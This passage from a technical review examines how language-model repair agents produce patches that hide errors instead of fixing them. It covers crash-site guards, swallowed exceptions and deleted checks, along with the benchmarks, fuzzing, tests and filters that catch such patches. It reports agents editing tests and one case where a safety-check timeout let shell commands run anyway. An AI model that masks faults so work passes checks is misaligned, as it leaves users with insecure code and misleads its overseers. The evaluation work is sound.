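A Python version of the function could have these two tests:

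```python
def test_suffix_without_digits():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        parse_number("L")

def test_suffix_with_digits():
    assert parse_number("12L") == 12
```

The first test passes only if the call raises a `ValueError`, Python's usual exception for text that isn't a valid number. The old function fails because it raises an `IndexError`. A masking patch that catches the `IndexError` and returns 0 also fails, because it raises nothing. A test that only checked that the call raised no exception would accept the masking patch and reject the correct fix.

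If the first test used `pytest.raises(Exception)`, it would miss the bug, because the `IndexError` from the old function would also make it pass. The second test is needed because a patch could pass the first by rejecting every number that ends in L.

Tests like these can also accept a correct patch that looks as if it masks an error. Nopol's patch for the Java bug deletes part of a condition that checked the number's format. Yu and colleagues judged the patch correct because a method called later makes the same check and throws the right exception.

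### Searching for new attacks on the patched program

Security bugs provide another source of expected results because, whatever else a program should do, an attacker shouldn't be able to cause the harmful effect that defines the vulnerability. A masking patch may block the known proof-of-concept exploit while other inputs still trigger the same fault.

Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, use this in a repair loop with two agents:

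1. The first agent receives a description of the vulnerability and writes a PoC. The system runs it to confirm that it works on the old program.
2. The second agent edits the program until the PoC no longer works.
3. The first agent looks for a different PoC that triggers the same vulnerability in the patched program.
4. If it finds one, the second agent has to block that too. The loop continues for up to four rounds, and the final patch has to block every PoC found along the way.

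A separate program, not the agents, runs each PoC and records one of three results: the attack worked, the patch blocked it, or the run was inconclusive. A timeout or a failed build counts as inconclusive, because otherwise a patch that broke the build would look like a successful fix. The system also stops the second agent from altering the PoCs and the first from weakening the program.

In 41 of 101 runs, the first agent found a new PoC after the patch had blocked the original one. The loop found 68 new PoCs in all. The success rate did not fall in later rounds, although few runs got that far. Four runs were still finding new PoCs when they reached the limit. The system rejected exact repeats but did not automatically check whether a new PoC differed in substance from earlier ones, so at most 41% of runs found a substantially different one.

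Iranmanesh and colleagues tested whether the final patches were better by using PoCs that people had written separately and that the agents never saw. One set contains attacks that the official fix blocks, and the other contains attacks that still work after it. The table shows the average share of these attacks that the patches blocked.

| Held-out attacks | Vulnerabilities | Single repair attempt | With one PoC | With the full loop |
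|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the official fix | 101 | 78.1% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Not blocked by the official fix | 40 | 42.1% | 47.1% | 62.5% |

The gains from giving the repair agent one PoC were small enough to be due to chance. The further gains from the loop were statistically significant, and the loop didn't lower the score for any vulnerability. Developers later closed 14 of the gaps that the official fixes had left, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. Even when a reference fix exists, it can therefore be a poor standard for security patches.

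The gains came from a minority of cases. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the full loop did better than a single attempt on the first set of attacks for 17 vulnerabilities, worse for 3, and the same for the other 81. With GLM 5.2, the loop blocked 92.1% of the first set and 79.5% of the second, and it found new PoCs in 47% of runs.

Searching for attacks can't catch a patch that blocks them by disabling the feature, as the unconditional return does. P2Patch therefore also runs the project's tests, and two people review each patch that passes. The review made a large difference for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which had 26 finished patches rejected. The reviewers' criteria included unintended changes to functionality and weakened security logic.

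### Reverting the patch

Another way to keep a broken build from counting as a fix is to remove the patch and run the PoC again. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) use this check in BugStone-E2E, a system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities similar to ones already fixed elsewhere. The PoC has to fail on the patched program and work again once the system reverts the patch. If a broken build or a missing file had stopped the PoC, it would usually still fail after the patch was reverted.

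The check is good evidence that the patch stopped the PoC, but it doesn't show that the patch fixed the fault. All four masking patches for the permission function would pass, because a record with no expiry date causes a crash without the patch and doesn't with it. The real fix gives the same two results.

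## How often do language models suppress the error, and which checks notice?

Few studies directly count patches that hide errors. Most count patches that pass a weak check but fail a stronger one, a group that also includes failed attempts at a real fix.

Le and colleagues did this for 112 past bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. An agent received a description of each bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but no PoC. Its patch then went through four checks:

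1. Build the patched program.
2. Run the PoC ten times. None of the runs may end in a crash related to the vulnerability.
3. Run the regression tests, which the project already had before the fix.
4. Add the developer's test and run the suite again.

| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed the regression tests | Passed the developer's test | Stopped the PoC but failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
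| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 87 (77.7%) | 109 (97.3%) | 49 (43.8%) | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 (84.8%) | 106 (94.6%) | 54 (48.2%) | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 101 (90.2%) | 106 (94.6%) | 68 (60.7%) | 33 |

With Opus 4.7, the regression tests rejected six patches and the developer's tests rejected 44. Of the 101 patches that stopped the PoC, 33 (32.7%) failed the developer's test. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 42%.

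In Le and colleagues' results, the number of patches that stopped the PoC rose by 14 between Sonnet 4.0 and Opus 4.7, and the number that passed the developer's test rose by 19. These figures don't support their conclusion that newer models are getting better at suppressing symptoms but not at satisfying developers' tests. The conclusion fits only the step from Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5, where eight more patches stopped the PoC and five more passed the developer's test. Each model ran only once, so differences of a few patches may be noise.

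The gap was widest in C and C++, where Sonnet 4.0's patches stopped the PoC for 23 of 25 bugs but passed the developer's test for nine.

### Other reasons to fail the developer's test

Le and colleagues don't separate masking patches from other failures among the 33 patches they report. One of their examples shows why this matters. PHP's `range()` function, which returns a list of values between two endpoints, crashed on the call `range(9.9, [])`. To decide whether both arguments were strings, the code added their numeric type codes. The sum for a decimal number and an empty array passed the test for two strings, so the function tried to read a string that wasn't there.

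PHP's developers replaced the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch could instead raise an error just before the unsafe read unless both arguments are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's older tests. But PHP is supposed to accept `range(9.9, '0')` by converting the string to a number, which the developers' fix still allows. The defensive patch rejects the call, so it fails the developers' test for being too strict, even though it hides nothing from the caller.

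A correct patch can also fail for reasons unrelated to its behaviour. In the Go web framework Fiber, an agent fixed a bug correctly and then extended an existing test. The evaluation script could not insert the developer's test, which changed the same file, so it recorded a failure. Such collisions affected about 32% of the cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now restore the affected test files before adding the developer's test.

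Masking patches could therefore make up well under a third of the patches that stopped the PoC. Their share could also be higher than the failures suggest, since a developer's narrow test may accept some of them.

### Crashes in the Linux kernel

Live-kBench, the benchmark in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, contains 534 Linux crashes found by Syzbot, Google's automated system for fuzzing the kernel. Many kernel crashes happen only on some runs, so the benchmark tries to reproduce each crash 25 times on the patched kernel.

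An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74.2% of the crashes. For 19.9% of the bugs, its patch stopped the crash and was also equivalent to the developers' fix, according to the benchmark's language-model judge. Gemini 3 Pro stopped 70.2% under the same spending limit and produced an equivalent patch for 14.7%.

The paper describes three common problems in patches that stop the crash without matching the developers' fix. Early returns bypass a failing check, and silent errors replace an error code with a valid value. Both are familiar ways to mask an error. Incoherent hotfixes stop the crash but leave other parts of the program's state, or the related error handling, inconsistent. For instance, a patch might skip a failing step without undoing the steps before it. Such a patch may be a sincere but incomplete attempt at a repair. The paper gives no counts for any of the three problems.

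The true share of valid patches lies between the equivalence rate and the crash-resolution rate. A valid patch has to stop the crash, so the crash-resolution rate is an upper limit. A patch equivalent to the developers' fix should be valid, so the equivalence rate is a lower limit. Patches that stop the crash but aren't equivalent to the developers' fix include some that solve the problem another way and some that only hide it. For Opus 4.5, the share of valid patches is between about 20% and 74%.

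Neither limit is exact, because the judge makes mistakes and developers' fixes can be wrong. A correct patch can also count as a failure if the same input then triggers a different bug elsewhere in the kernel. This happened with some of the 52 bugs that an agent running Gemini 3 Pro never resolved in ten attempts. Equivalence also depends partly on what the model saw in training. Gemini 3 Pro matched the developers' fix for 16.7% of bugs fixed before its training cutoff and 13.6% of those fixed afterwards.

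A small manual inspection suggests that the true rate may be nearer the bottom of the range. In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025) examined 31 GPT-4o kernel patches that had stopped the crash. They judged ten plausibly correct and seven helpful, meaning that these seven changed the right functions without properly addressing the cause. The other 14 had little or nothing in common with the kernel developers' fix. The developers of CrashFixer, another kernel repair agent, had reported similar shares: 33% plausibly correct, 15% helpful and 52% wrong.

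If a third of the crash-stopping patches from Opus 4.5 were correct, its valid rate would be about 24%. This is a rough guess because GPT-4o is a much older model, and because Shehada and colleagues called a patch plausibly correct only if it followed the same logic as the developers' fix, which could have excluded good alternatives.

Shehada and colleagues also found that even the basic crash check can be too lenient. About a third of their bugs had reproducers that didn't trigger the crash every time, so a patch that does nothing can pass by luck. An earlier kernel benchmark, kGym, ran each reproducer on one virtual machine for ten minutes and reported a success rate of 5.38% for its own repair method. When Shehada and colleagues tested that method on their own set of 143 bugs, using 26 machines, its success rate was 1.4%. They attribute the drop to unreliable reproducers.

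### Letting the agent test for the crash

An agent can keep revising its patch if it can check whether the crash still happens. An agent running Gemini 3 Pro on Live-kBench stopped 58.1% of the crashes without this feedback and 75.0% with it. The share of patches equivalent to the developers' fix barely changed, from 15.0% to 15.3%.

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* treats this as confirmation that suppression accounts for part of the gain. The evidence is suggestive, but equivalence is a narrow standard, so the extra patches could include valid repairs that are designed differently.

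Le and colleagues saw a similar pattern using a more flexible standard. For the 62 Go bugs, they gave Sonnet 4.0 the source code of the PoC they would later use to test its patch. The number of patches that stopped the PoC rose from 43 to 59, but the number that passed the developer's test rose only from 26 to 30. For the C and C++ bugs, the PoC was usually a binary file that the model could not easily interpret, and providing it changed neither number.

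When the Live-kBench agent was told which files the developers had changed, it stopped fewer crashes (69.4%) but produced slightly more equivalent patches (17.2%). One explanation is that an agent that hasn't located the fault can still suppress the crash where it appears.

### Related crashes and harmless inputs

The place where a program crashed is easy to find because the crash report lists the functions that were running (the crash stack). In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) first examined patches for SEC-bench, an older benchmark that accepts any patch that stops a single PoC. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex agent, passed 97.3% of the benchmark's 300 tasks. In 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed the bug outside the crash stack, but the agent edited a function on the crash stack in 64% of those 92.

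A patch that edits a function on the crash stack can mask the fault, though it doesn't always, and one of the agent's patches shows how. In mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, the compiler is supposed to pack a method call's arguments into an array if there are 15 or more. Because of a wrong constant, it sometimes left them unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the compiled code then tried to read an ordinary value as an array and crashed.

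The developers corrected the constant in the compiler, while the agent added a check at the point of the crash that the value was an array. This stops the reported crash, but similar calls to another method still crash. If the first argument is an array, the check passes, and mruby unpacks that array as if it held all the arguments. The method then runs on the wrong data and returns a wrong answer without any error.

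Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to catch patches like this. It has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects, and in every one the real fix lies outside the crash stack. They moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the projects and rewrote the surrounding code, because about a quarter of the agents' patches on SEC-bench had closely matched the developers' own. They also wrote or corrected a reference fix for each task. Every patch has to pass these checks:

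1. Fuzz the vulnerable program for 20 minutes, spending half the time on inputs that follow the path of the original PoC. Collect the inputs that crash this program but not the one with the reference fix. None may cause a memory error in the patched program.
2. Collect benign inputs, which cause no memory error in either the vulnerable program or the one with the reference fix. The patched program must handle them without a memory error and produce the same output as the reference fix.
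3. Run the project's unit tests. The patched program must pass every test that the reference fix passes.

| Agent and model | Stopped the original PoC | Stopped all crashing inputs | Passed the benign inputs and unit tests | Passed everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
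| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

Testing patches with only the single PoC inflated scores and also ranked the models misleadingly. GPT-5 stopped the PoC far more often than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks. Raising the limit for Codex from $5 to $25 per task increased its score by only 2.3 percentage points, so money was not the main obstacle.

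Shen and colleagues examined patches that stopped the original PoC but failed the other checks. Most often, the patch added a local guard near the crash, such as a bounds check, a null check or an early return, but left other routes to the same fault open. This accounted for 41 of 81 such failures for Codex and 47 of 87 for Claude Code. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex enlarged one buffer just before it overflowed, but the same bad values could still overflow other arrays.

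These guards make up about 20% of Codex's patches that stopped the PoC and 23% of Claude Code's. This is one of the more direct measurements of masking by recent models, but it probably overstates the rate on ordinary bugs, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks where a fix at the crash site would be in the wrong place.

Agents also deleted the code that crashed. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, the Buttercup agent stopped an overflow by removing the whole block that extracts details of encrypted connections. Less often, some patches added a check so broad that it rejected valid inputs.

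Comparing outputs caught wrong patches that the other checks missed. On average, 95.7% of patches caused no memory error on benign inputs, but only 75.5% gave the same output as the reference fix. Without the output comparison, the average score would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. Shen and colleagues inspected all 18 Codex patches that failed only this comparison and found that all were wrong.

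Still, on inputs that used to crash, PatchBench checks only that the memory error is gone. It doesn't compare outputs there, because a correct patch may either reject such an input or find a valid way to handle it. Suppose someone applied the same method to the permission function, counting an uncaught exception as the error. A record with no expiry date would be a crashing input, so the method would check only that the function no longer crashed, not whether it let the editor in. The patch that swallows the exception and the one that substitutes a default would both pass unless a unit test covered that record.

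In a manual review, 7.1% of the Codex patches that had passed every check still left part of the cause unfixed.

### What reviewers found after 12 hours of fuzzing

More fuzzing helps only to a limited extent. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* compares Codex with Kumushi, an agent that gathers evidence about where a fault began before writing a patch. Both ran GPT-5.2 on 178 C and C++ vulnerabilities. Patches that stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests were then run against every crashing variant a fuzzer found in 12 hours. Three reviewers independently judged whether each remaining patch repaired the cause or only a symptom, and the majority decided.

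| | Codex | Kumushi |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped the PoC and passed the tests | 174 | 175 |
| Rejected by fuzzed variants | 21 | 23 |
| Survived, but judged a symptom fix | 34 | 23 |
| Survived and judged a root-cause fix | 119 | 129 |

Fuzzing and review together found 101 inadequate patches, of which fuzzing caught 44. The true figure for fuzzing may be a little lower, because a fuzzer can trigger an unrelated bug and reject a good patch. For Codex, about 32% of the patches that passed the PoC and the tests were inadequate. This is close to the share that failed the developer's test in Le and colleagues' experiment, although the two studies used different models, bugs and standards.

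The 57 symptom fixes show in the most detail what gets past these checks. Twenty were guards at the crash site, and nine were guards further along from the fault. Eight masked a bad value, and eight let the program continue with corrupted data. Only three simply blocked the input that triggered the crash, and Codex wrote all three.

One of the crash-site guards was in libsndfile, a library for reading audio files. A malformed file could give a block size that didn't fit the audio format, and the decoder would then write past the end of its buffer. Codex's work record shows that it identified the missing block-size check. After reading more of the code, it dropped most of that check and made the decoder skip any write that would overflow. Kumushi's patch rejects the file before decoding starts.

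Deciding what counts as a root cause takes judgment. Pairs of reviewers gave the same label to Codex's patches 81% of the time and to Kumushi's 86% of the time. The reviewers could refer to the developers' fix but did not treat it as automatically correct.

### Access-control bugs

Crashes don't reliably reveal bugs in passwords and permissions, because a program can let the wrong person in and keep running normally. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 230 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, using a proof-of-concept exploit (PoC) and the project's unit tests for each one.

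One of these vulnerabilities was in a Prometheus library that adds password protection to monitoring software. Checking a password is slow, so the library stored the result of each check in a cache. It built each entry's key by joining the username, the stored password hash and the typed password, with no separator between them. An attacker could therefore choose a username and password that produced a misleading key and bypass the login. The developers fixed this by adding a separator.

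A model-written patch removed the typed password from the key instead. This stopped the attack in the PoC, so the patch would have passed if the PoC were the only check. A unit test caught the mistake by logging in as `alice` with the right password, then checking that a second attempt with a wrong password is refused. Wei and colleagues say only that the patch disrupts normal authentication, but judging from the code, the cache would probably accept any password for a user after one successful login, which is a new way for the login check to fail open.

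Thirteen models and agents produced 638 patches that stopped a PoC, and 81 of them (13%) failed the unit tests. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Still, a project's existing tests can catch some faulty patches that a PoC misses, though they rejected very few in Le and colleagues' experiment.

Without a PoC, those tests can miss many insecure patches. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) evaluated 319 patches that a Gemini Flash model wrote for 64 Java vulnerabilities. (The paper gives the model's version as both 2.0 and 3.0.) Of the 112 patches that passed every functional test, 33 (29%) left the program open to attack.

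Results were worse for permission bugs, where ten of the 20 patches passed the functional tests but seven of those ten remained exploitable. These 20 patches cover only four bugs, with five patches for each. Al-Maamari doesn't count suppressed errors as a category, but does count patches that removed too much functionality, and found only four among all 319. Most of the failures came from choosing the wrong repair, which often left the code both vulnerable and partly broken.

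### Which checks catch which edits

None of the studies in this section ran anti-pattern rules or trained patch-correctness classifiers on these patches. The closest evidence on classifiers comes from Williams and colleagues, who tested detectors on RepairLLaMA's patches and found that none did significantly better than guessing. They did not report results by type of masking edit.

The table below combines the results in this section with earlier examples. "Measured" means someone ran the check on model-written patches with that kind of edit, although some entries are based on a single patch. "Inferred" means the answer follows from how the check works, often from the permission example. "Untested" means there is too little evidence for either label.

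The entries that mention one case come from three patches: the Prometheus patch, the SymPy patch that skipped a check when evaluation was off, and the Django patch for JSON data. The Django patch appears in two columns because it both caught an exception and returned a placeholder.

| Check | Deleted or weakened check | Early return or guard at the crash | Swallowed exception | Substituted value |
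|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PoC | misses (measured) | misses (measured) | misses (inferred) | misses (measured) |
| Project's existing tests | caught one case (measured) | often miss (measured) | often miss (inferred) | often miss (measured) |
| Related crashing inputs | miss if the crashing code no longer runs (inferred) | catch some (measured) | miss if the handler covers them (inferred) | miss some (measured) |
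| Output on benign inputs, compared with a reference fix | catches if those inputs use the check (inferred) | catches some (measured) | misses if only crashing inputs change (inferred) | misses if only crashing inputs change (inferred) |
| Developer's test | missed one case (measured) | untested | caught one case (measured) | caught one case (measured) |
| Test written from the bug report | untested | untested | missed one case (measured) | missed one case (measured) |
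| Inputs newly accepted or rejected, compared with the old program | flags (inferred) | flags if ordinary inputs change (inferred) | flags if it lets someone in (inferred) | flags if it lets someone in (inferred) |
| Anti-pattern rules | catch many deletions (inferred) | catch early returns, but also correct guards (inferred) | unclear (untested) | miss (inferred) |
| Linter rules for exception handlers | miss (inferred) | miss (inferred) | catch broad or empty handlers (measured) | miss (inferred) |
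| Patch-correctness classifiers | untested | untested | untested | untested |

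## What does filtering cost, and in what order should the checks run?

No single check catches every kind of masking edit, so a repair system that relies on automatic checks needs several. But if any of them rejects the only correct patch for a bug, the bug stays unfixed.

Song and Oh (2025), in *Enhancing APR with PRISM*, measured this loss on ten Java repair tools. For each bug, a tool lists plausible patches in the order it found them. Song and Oh ran several filters over these lists and recorded whether the first remaining patch was correct. A filter helps when it removes wrong patches listed before a correct one, and hurts when it removes the correct one.

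The table adds up the results for all ten tools, so a bug counts once for each tool that fixed it. The last column gives the number of patches a reviewer would read, in order, before reaching the first correct one for each bug.

| Filter | Wrong patches removed | Correct patches removed | Bugs with a correct patch first | Bugs with any correct patch | Patches to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 176 | 213 | 609 |
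| PATCH-SIM | 223 (17%) | 197 (33%) | 127 | 156 | 490 |
| ODS | 1,071 (79%) | 429 (73%) | 58 | 69 | 100 |
| Shibboleth | none | none | 152 | 213 | 555 |
| PRISM | 329 (24%) | 7 (1%) | 185 | 213 | 537 |

(Shibboleth only reorders the patches, putting those that change the code and its test coverage least near the top.)

ODS had the highest detection rate by far, but it left no correct patch for 144 of the 213 bugs. PATCH-SIM, which compares the statements that run before and after a patch, removed a larger share of the correct patches than of the wrong ones. Only Song and Oh's own filter, PRISM, increased the number of bugs whose first patch was correct.

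The reading counts can be misleading because they leave out bugs with no correct patch. Much of ODS's apparent 84% reduction in reading comes from bugs that dropped out of the count. Dividing by the number of bugs still included gives 2.9 patches per bug without a filter, 3.1 with PATCH-SIM and 2.5 with PRISM. PATCH-SIM didn't reduce the reading per bug, although the mix of bugs also changed.

### How PRISM decides

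PRISM doesn't rank patches. It deletes the ones it judges wrong and leaves the rest in the tool's own order. It tries to judge what an edit does, because edits that look alike can have opposite effects. Both of these patches, shortened here, reverse a check for a missing value:

```diff
 // correct
-if (dataset != null) {
+if (dataset == null) {
     return result;
 }
 count = dataset.getRowCount();

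 // wrong
-if (masd != null) {
+if (masd == null) {
     result = masd.getMean();
 }
 return result;
```

ODS rejected both the correct patch and the wrong one. The correct patch makes the method return early only when there is no data. The wrong one makes it crash when the value is missing and return an empty result otherwise, so the method can never return a mean.

PRISM uses static analysis to find 11 properties of the old and patched programs, such as which exceptions they can throw, which methods always return the same value and where a missing value is certain to cause a crash. It records whether the patch added, removed or kept each property. A learning algorithm then searches for a logical formula that accepts at least 90% of the correct training patches and rejects as many wrong patches as possible.

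This limit on false rejections matters as much as the properties do. In tests on projects left out of the training data, PRISM rejected 51% of wrong patches when it had to keep 70% of the correct ones, but only 34% when it had to keep 90%. Song and Oh chose 90% because it removed the most wrong patches without reducing the number of bugs fixed. This tuning is probably part of the reason the table shows no drop in bugs fixed.

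Several of the signs PRISM learned match edits that hide errors. Of the patches it correctly rejected, 19% made a method always return the same value, and 18% removed an exception the developers had intended. One of these deleted the exception that a numerical method throws when `fa * fb >= 0.0`. But one condition in the formula is that the patch removes a crash caused by a missing value, and a patch that hides such a crash can also meet that condition. Also, none of the ten tools is a coding agent.

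Song and Oh also turned the clearest signs into a fixed set of rules. These rules removed 641 wrong patches, almost twice as many as PRISM did, and left 286 patches to read. But they also left 13 bugs with no correct patch.

### What a second filter adds

The patch counts in this worked example come from Le and colleagues. With Claude Opus 4.7, 101 patches stopped the PoC, of which 68 passed the developer's test and 33 failed it. The example counts the 68 as good and the 33 as bad. It also assumes two filters, A and B, with hypothetical error rates: each rejects 60% of bad patches and 10% of good ones, and they make their mistakes independently.

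| Patches remaining | Good | Bad | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the PoC | 68 | 33 | 67% |
| After filter A | 61 | 13 | 82% |
| After filters A and B | 55 | 5 | 91% |

Each added filter loses nearly as many good patches as the one before but removes far fewer bad ones, because fewer are left to catch. Filter A removes about 20 bad patches and loses 7 good ones. Filter B removes 8 more bad patches and loses another 6 good ones. A third filter with the same rates would remove about 3 more bad patches and lose another 5 or 6 good ones.

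The gain from filter B also depends on whether its misses are independent of filter A's. Suppose neither filter can detect 11 of the 33 bad patches, which swallow an exception. Each filter can still reject 60% of all the bad patches by catching 90% of the other 22. Filter A still leaves 13 bad patches, but filter B then leaves 11, rather than the 5 it would leave if the misses were independent, and it still rejects the extra good patches. If B misses every bad patch that A misses, it removes only good patches, and the share of good patches among those left falls from 82% to 81%.

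This can easily happen with masking patches. The anti-pattern rules, PATCH-SIM and Opad's crash check all accept the substituted default in the permission example, so running all three is no better than running one. A useful second filter should rely on a different kind of evidence, such as a stated policy or a list of newly accepted inputs.

Few studies measure how many wrong patches two filters both catch. On the 110 wrong patches used to compare them, the anti-pattern rules and PATCH-SIM caught the same 13, where about 15 would be expected if their detections were independent. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, tests generated from the reference fix caught 18 of 20 overfitting patches and PATCH-SIM caught 10. Eight patches were caught by both, and together the two methods caught all 20. But those tests need a reference fix, so this pair can't check a patch for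 a bug that hasn't been fixed yet.

Wu and colleagues calculate a larger overlap for the SWE-bench patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu examined. The developers' wider tests and PatchDiff both flagged 45 of the patches, compared with about 20 expected by chance. This doesn't prove that the two checks miss the same bad patches, since any two checks that work will catch some of the same ones. To find out, someone would have to label the patches that neither check flagged.

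### Putting the checks in order

If the patches are fixed and each check always gives the same verdict, the order doesn't affect which patches survive. It affects only the cost, because a patch that fails an early check never reaches the later ones. Suppose check A costs $c_A$ per patch and rejects a share $r_A$, and check B costs $c_B$ and rejects $r_B$ whatever A decides. Running A first costs $c_A + (1-r_A)\,c_B$ per patch, which is cheaper than running B first whenever

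$$\frac{c_A}{r_A} < \frac{c_B}{r_B}$$

The check with the lowest cost per rejection should run first. A model judge that costs $0.02 per patch and rejects 10% of patches costs $0.20 per rejection. A test run that costs $0.28 and rejects 25% costs $1.12, so the judge should run before the tests.

For masking patches, a sensible order is:

1. Restore any test files that the patch changed.
2. Apply the edit rules, and attach any warnings to the patch.
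3. Build the program, then run the PoC and the existing tests.
4. Compare the patched program with the old one, and list inputs that it newly accepts or rejects.
5. Generate new tests from the bug report and run them.
6. Give the patch, the warnings and the list of changed inputs to a person.

Restoring the test files takes almost no time, and step 3 means little without it. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found four that run the existing tests from files an agent may have edited or deleted. An agent may have changed a test because it was out of date, so the change isn't proof of cheating. The system should run the original test and show the reviewer the proposed change.

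The edit rules also take almost no compute, but they flag too many correct patches to be used for outright rejection. Yang and colleagues point out that repair tools use simpler edits than people do, so even a correct patch from such a tool can look crude. The rules are still useful as warnings, because reviewers can use them to decide where to look.

Costs start to rise when a check has to run the program. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* gives figures for the Linux kernel, an expensive case. One test job takes 18.7 minutes on average and costs an estimated $0.28 at January 2026 prices. It compiles the patched kernel and tries five times to reproduce the crash, but doesn't run a regression suite. A patch that doesn't compile fails in about two minutes. Running the job on all 101 patches in the example would cost about $28 and take 31 hours of machine time, which could be split across several machines.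 A person's time costs far more, so even this check should come before human review.

Doing fewer repeated runs to save money can miss crashes. In the benchmark's final evaluation, which makes 25 attempts per patch, 285 of 5,340 patches survived the first five attempts and crashed in a later one. A short run is good enough to reject patches early, but a patch should pass the longer run before anyone accepts it.

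Running existing tests can be slow and still improve patch selection only slightly. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to choose one patch from several agents' attempts at the same bug. Choosing the patch that the most agents had produced solved 384 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Discarding candidates that failed the regression tests first raised this to 392, but took an estimated 386 seconds per bug. The paper's own method, PatchFusion, finds edits that recur across the candidates and can combine parts of several patches. It solved 426 tasks without running any tests, and each decision took about 3 milliseconds.

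A system that chooses among candidates always returns a patch, but it can discard the only correct one. At least one candidate solved the task in 443 of the 500 cases, so PatchFusion failed on at least 17 tasks that an agent had already solved. "Solved" here also means only that the patch passed the benchmark's tests. Agreement among agents is weak evidence that a patch doesn't hide an error, because if several agents add the same guard at the crash site, the vote will select it.

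Generated tests come late because they require model calls and often reject correct patches. Running them can also reduce the number of repairs by taking time away from trying other patches. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which larger test suites reduced overfitting but, because they took longer to run, sometimes led to fewer correct fixes within the same time limit.

The order also matters if the agent can see the results and try again. In the kernel benchmark, an agent running Gemini 3 Pro used the crash test 1.8 times per bug on average, and waited 33 minutes for it, compared with less than 5 for the model. Wu and colleagues warn that even a pass-or-fail result can influence a search, so a check the agent has used is no longer independent evidence. At least one of steps 4 and 5 should therefore stay hidden until the agent has finished.

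Cambronero and colleagues at Google skip bugs that the agent is unlikely to fix. This avoids running the repair attempt, but it also gives up any correct patch the agent might have found.

### Reject the patch or ask a person?

Let $q$ be the probability that a patch is wrong. Suppose a human review always reaches the right answer and carries a loss of 1, while rejecting a correct patch carries a loss of 5 and accepting a wrong one a loss of 10. Accepting the patch without review has an expected loss of $10q$, which is lower than the loss from a review if $q$ is below 10%. Rejecting it without review has an expected loss of $5(1-q)$, which is lower than the loss from a review only if $q$ is above 80%. A person should review patches with $q$ between these two thresholds.

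Applying this rule to the two hypothetical filters gives a better policy than rejecting every patch that either one dislikes:

| Filters that object | Good patches | Bad patches | Share that are bad | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 55 | 5 | 9% | accept |
| One | 12 | 16 | 56% | review |
| Both | 1 | 12 | 95% | reject |

A patch flagged by only one filter is only slightly more likely to be bad than good. Reviewing those 28 patches instead of rejecting them would save about 12 good ones. Filter B would also have to check the patches that A flagged, but the extra cost is small. If B were the kernel test, those 27 extra runs would cost less than $8.

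The thresholds depend on what the code does. For a permission check, accepting a wrong patch might count as a loss of 50 units instead of 10. The limit for accepting a patch without review would then fall to 2%, so even patches that passed both filters would need review.

A check that fails to run should return "uncertain" rather than a pass or a rejection, because a failure such as a timeout is not evidence about the patch. When a filter crashed in their experiment, Song and Oh treated the patch as correct. That is reasonable when measuring what a filter removes, but a live system that did the same would let through patches it hadn't checked. Le and colleagues encountered a similar failure in Claude Code, which asks a smaller model whether each shell command is safe. In their setup the request couldn't reach that model, so each command waited about two minutes and then ran anyway.

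People who review patches also need the option to answer "uncertain". Wang, Pradel and Liu could not decide on 51 of the 77 suspicious patches they inspected. The share of incorrect patches is 29% if the uncertain ones count as correct, 95% if they count as incorrect, and 85% if they are left out. Readers can see this difference only if the uncertain patches have their own column.

Forced labels can also do harm later because, as Le and colleagues note, developers use records of agents' work to train new models. If a masking patch is labeled "correct", training rewards masking. Training also discourages good repairs if they are labeled "wrong" because a test timed out.

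### What to record at each step

Wu and colleagues propose a minimum record for any claim that a patch is correct:

- the bug report, the version of the code, and everything the model saw, including test verdicts
- how many patches the system tried, how it chose one, and its limits on time and money
- where each test came from and what determines its expected result
- the outcome of every test, with skipped tests, retries and unresolved runs listed separately
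- the evidence behind each human judgment, including disagreements and uncertain cases
- the number of patches entering and leaving each filter, and what the filter cost

The list of test outcomes matters because errors can occur after the tests finish. Wu and colleagues cite an audit of SWE-bench that fixed the program for reading test logs. This fix alone changed the recorded results of 64 patches on one version of the benchmark and 79 on another, overlapping version.

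For a series of filters, they recommend recording how many new faults each stage finds, how many correct patches it loses and how many uncertain cases it adds. They also advise choosing thresholds on one set of tasks and testing them on another. Nobody has yet tested whether the protocol leads to better decisions, but the two-filter example shows why the separate counts help. Adding filter B raises overall accuracy only from 80% to 82%, but it removes 8 bad patches and loses 6 good ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the code protects.
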